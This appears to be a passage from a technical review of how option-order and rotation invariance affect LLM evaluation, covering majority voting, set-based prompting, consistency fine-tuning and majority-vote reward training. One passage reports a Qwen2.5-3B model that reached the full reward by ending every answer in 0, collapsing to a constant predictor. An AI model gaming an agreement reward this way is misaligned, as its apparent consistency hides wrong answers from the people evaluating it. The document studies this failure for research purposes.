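The simplest way to make a model's answers independent of rotation is to ask the question in every rotation and take a majority vote. Starting from a different rotation gives the same four questions and the same four votes. If the model is deterministic and a rule based on the content of the options settles any ties, the winner can't change, so the flip rate across rotations is zero for every model, however weak.

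Another method is to show the model one option at a time, ask for a score from 0 to 100, and choose the option with the highest score. The model never sees the options together, so reordering them can't change its answer either. The table gives Hanna and Feng's results for both methods on MMLU.

| Model | Flip rate, direct (%) | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, majority vote (%) | Accuracy, separate scores (%) |
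|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 20.3 | 81.8 | 82.1 | 82.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22.5 | 84.5 | 85.4 | 85.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.2 | 74.3 | 75.2 | 67.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.7 | 59.1 | 61.9 | 55.9 |

Across both tests, voting raised accuracy by 0.3 to 3.4 points. Llama went from flipping on more than half of the MMLU questions to flipping on none, but its accuracy rose by less than three points. Separate scoring helped in three of the eight cases and hurt in the other five. One reason it hurt is that models often gave the top score to more than one option. Llama did this on 27% of the MMLU questions, and its accuracy could be anywhere from 47% to 68% depending on how the ties are broken. Separate scoring also can't handle an option such as "all of the above", because the model doesn't see the other options. On the 78 MMLU questions with such options, it was 12 to 23 points less accurate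 than direct answering.

A user can still estimate the error rate of the voted answers by recording how often the separate answers disagree before counting the votes. In all eight cases, applying the line to this pre-vote flip rate gives an error rate within four percentage points of the one measured after the vote. This works because voting changes accuracy only a little.

Set-based prompting, introduced in *Order-Independence Without Fine Tuning* (2024), removes the order of the options inside the model. A language model normally numbers tokens by position and lets each token draw on the ones before it. Set-based prompting starts all the options at the same position number and stops each option from drawing on the others, while the text that follows can draw on all of them. The paper proves that shuffling the options then can't change the output.

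The paper tested this on models from the GPT-2, Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, without further training. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, every model except Llama 3 8B Instruct scored within the range set by ordinary prompting with the options in normal and reversed order. On MMLU, the paper compared set-based prompting with ordinary prompting in all 24 option orders for some of the models. The Llama 2 models did about as well as in a typical order or better, but Llama 3 did as badly as in its worst order. The paper suggests that set-based prompting may hurt accuracy because the model can't compare the options as it reads them and because the format is unlike anything in its training.

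Image classifiers can have the same property. Suppose a classifier averages its outputs over an image and copies of it rotated by 90, 180 and 270 degrees. It gives the same prediction for all four, because it averages over the same four images whichever one it is given. Rotation-invariant networks have this property built into their layers. It holds even if the network's weights are random, so agreement under quarter turns would be perfect before any training.

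Self-agreement can't rank models that are all invariant by design, because they all score 1. Their accuracy can still change a lot, as Brown and McIlroy (2025), in *Order Independence With Finetuning*, showed by training two Llama 2 models on MMLU questions in the set-based format. They compared two training objectives. Standard cross-entropy training raises the probability of the correct answer. The other objective, a contrastive loss, also compares it with the wrong answers:

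L = max(0, m − (p − n)),

where p is the average log-probability per token of the correct answer, n is the highest such value among the wrong answers, and m is the margin by which p should exceed n. The loss is zero once the correct answer leads by at least m.

Under set-based prompting, contrastive training raised accuracy and cross-entropy training lowered it. This also held on CommonsenseQA and ARC-Challenge, which the models hadn't trained on. Brown and McIlroy attribute the difference to cross-entropy's weak penalty for a wrong answer that scores nearly as high as the right one. Shuffling the options couldn't change any of these models' answers before or after training, so measuring their self-agreement would not have shown that some had improved and others had got worse.

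### Training with labels

Most training for consistency doesn't guarantee invariance, so agreement can still vary. In *RoParQ*, Choi (2025) fine-tuned three small models so that, before answering a question, they restate it, paraphrase it, and check that the same option still seems right. Each test question had three wordings, and each model answered every wording with the options in eight orders. To measure consistency, Choi took the standard deviation of accuracy across each question's three wordings, averaged it over the questions, and converted the average to a logarithmic score. The table converts these scores back to a spread in percentage points, and a smaller spread means a more consistent model.

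| Model and questions | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) | Spread before (points) | Spread after (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, general knowledge | 78.1 | 79.8 | 22.0 | 16.2 |
| Mistral-7B, general knowledge | 69.7 | 73.5 | 15.8 | 13.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, general knowledge | 80.2 | 82.1 | 13.9 | 13.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 73.8 | 68.5 | 26.4 | 20.1 |
| Mistral-7B, maths | 34.4 | 40.5 | 15.1 | 16.3 |
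| Qwen3-4B, maths | 94.2 | 95.1 | 4.5 | 3.5 |

Consistency and accuracy improved together in four of the six cases. On maths, however, Llama became more consistent but lost more than five points of accuracy, while Mistral became less consistent but gained six. Llama's gains in consistency are also less impressive than they look, because Choi selected questions that Llama had answered reliably in some wordings but not in others. Almost any change to Llama would tend to make it look more consistent on those questions. The measure also requires labels, because it compares accuracies instead of answers.

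A better test adds a reward for consistency to training that is otherwise the same. *Mitigating Selection Bias in Large Language Models via Permutation-Aware GRPO* (Zheng, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) does this with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to a prompt and makes the ones with above-average rewards more likely. The model answers each multiple-choice question eight times in each of five option orders. An answer earns one reward if it is correct and another if it matches the most frequent choice among all 40.

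The next table shows the effect of adding only the second reward to ordinary GRPO training of Llama-3.1-8B. In the first four tests, the model chooses the better of two responses, and consistency is how often it chooses the same response in both orders. TinyMMLU is a small sample of MMLU. In the last three tests, consistency is the modal share over all 24 orders.

| Test | Accuracy without the reward (%) | Accuracy with it (%) | Consistency without it (%) | Consistency with it (%) |
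|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 75.7 | 75.2 | 80.6 | 83.1 |
| JudgeBench | 48.2 | 48.0 | 56.1 | 56.5 |
| PreferenceBench | 82.2 | 82.6 | 85.1 | 85.9 |
| RewardBench | 70.9 | 70.6 | 76.9 | 79.0 |
| GPQA | 29.5 | 29.9 | 55.6 | 56.4 |
| ARC-Challenge | 89.0 | 87.8 | 92.1 | 92.3 |
| TinyMMLU | 67.3 | 67.1 | 77.9 | 78.8 |

Consistency rose on all seven tests, by 1.1 points on average, while accuracy fell on five and was 0.2 points lower on average. Most of these changes are small enough to be noise, but accuracy did not appear to rise with consistency. Zheng and colleagues' full method also compares each answer's reward with the average for all 40, so the model gains little from doing well in one favourable order. The full method raised both accuracy and consistency on every test compared with ordinary GRPO.

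Even when modal share and accuracy both rise, an old rule for estimating accuracy from modal share can stop working. Before this training, Qwen3-8B had a modal share of 48.2% on GPQA and an accuracy of 32.5%, a gap of about 16 points. After the full method, the figures were 72.4% and 42.3%, a gap of about 30 points. Subtracting 16 points from the new modal share would overestimate the model's accuracy by about 14 points.

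### Rewarding agreement without labels

Zheng and colleagues' correctness reward used the answer key. Some recent training methods use no key and reward only agreement. The model answers the same unchanged prompt many times, and each answer that matches the most frequent one earns a reward. Because the prompt is not transformed, these methods are only indirect evidence about training on transformed inputs, but the risk seems to be the same.

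*Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that this reward drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right. Suppose a model has ten questions. On six, it gives the right answer 60% of the time. On the other four, it gives one particular wrong answer 50% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. Its accuracy is 48%. If training on each question follows the proof, the model ends up always right on the six and always wrong on the four. Accuracy rises to 60%, but agreement rises to 100% and no longer distinguishes right answers from wrong ones.

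The outcome therefore depends on how often the most frequent answer is right before training. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the majority answer is wrong much more often on harder questions. On AIME 2024, *From the Inside Out* (2026) compared training Qwen2.5-7B on majority votes with training it on the true answers. Agreement rose much faster with majority votes, but without a matching improvement in accuracy.

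Training can also go wrong in a way that the proof for single questions doesn't cover. All the questions share the same weights, so training can produce the constant predictor, a model that earns the reward on every question by always giving the same answer. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) gives an example from Qwen2.5-3B, trained on science questions with majority-vote rewards. The model correctly worked out 68.4 grams for a question about making a sugar solution and τ₀/k for one about the top speed of a wheel, but gave 0 as its final answer to both. All its other attempts also ended in 0, so it received the full reward.

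Such failures may appear late in training. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority-vote training improved a model at first and then collapsed. It describes safeguards that reduce the problem, such as discarding questions where the vote is too uncertain, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) argues, more favourably, that majority-vote rewards can sometimes replace verified ones. It examines whether the errors in the votes across a whole batch of questions share a component. If they don't, they presumably push the model in unrelated directions and partly cancel, while the correct votes reinforce one another. That could explain why training on some wrong votes still improves a model. An error shared by many questions, such as always answering 0, wouldn't cancel. Even if accuracy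 improves, the model's agreement with itself is a poor check on whether the training worked, because the model was trained to produce that agreement.

### Held-out transformations

A transformation is a poor test of a model whose training or answering procedure already used it. If a model votes over the four rotations, testing it on those rotations shows nothing. The reversed order and its rotations are a better test because the vote never used them. A paraphrase is better still because it changes the wording, which the vote is even less likely to correct for.

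The earlier results for image classifiers fit this advice. Flips and crops worked poorly for ranking Ng and colleagues' models, and the ResNet-50s trained on heavily altered images did not follow the general trend on ImageNet-A. Neither result isolates the effect of training on a particular transformation.

Held-out transformations are only a partial remedy. Many suppliers don't publish which transformations they used in training, so a buyer may not know which ones are new to the model. A model can also repeat the same error under a new transformation as easily as under an old one.

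Zheng and colleagues come closest to testing the remedy. They trained Llama-3.1-8B using a combined swap, in which a response that moved from first place to second also changed its letter from A to B. They then tested the model by swapping only the letters or only the places. On PreferenceBench, consistency was 87.2% under the combined swap, 62.8% when only the letters were swapped, and 66.9% when only the places were. On GPQA, however, consistency was higher under the letter-only swap (67.2%) and the place-only swap (65.0%) than under the combined swap (57.2%).

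The PreferenceBench result shows that a held-out change can reveal inconsistency that the trained one misses. But accuracy also fell from 86% to about 75% under the new changes, so the unfamiliar formats may have made the task harder. Zheng and colleagues report these figures only for the trained model, so it is unclear how much of its consistency carried over from training. No study in this section, including theirs, tests whether agreement under held-out changes predicts accuracy better than agreement under the trained ones. A direct test would measure agreement across paraphrases in models trained to ignore option order, then check whether a rule fitted to ordinary models still predicts their accuracy from that agreement.
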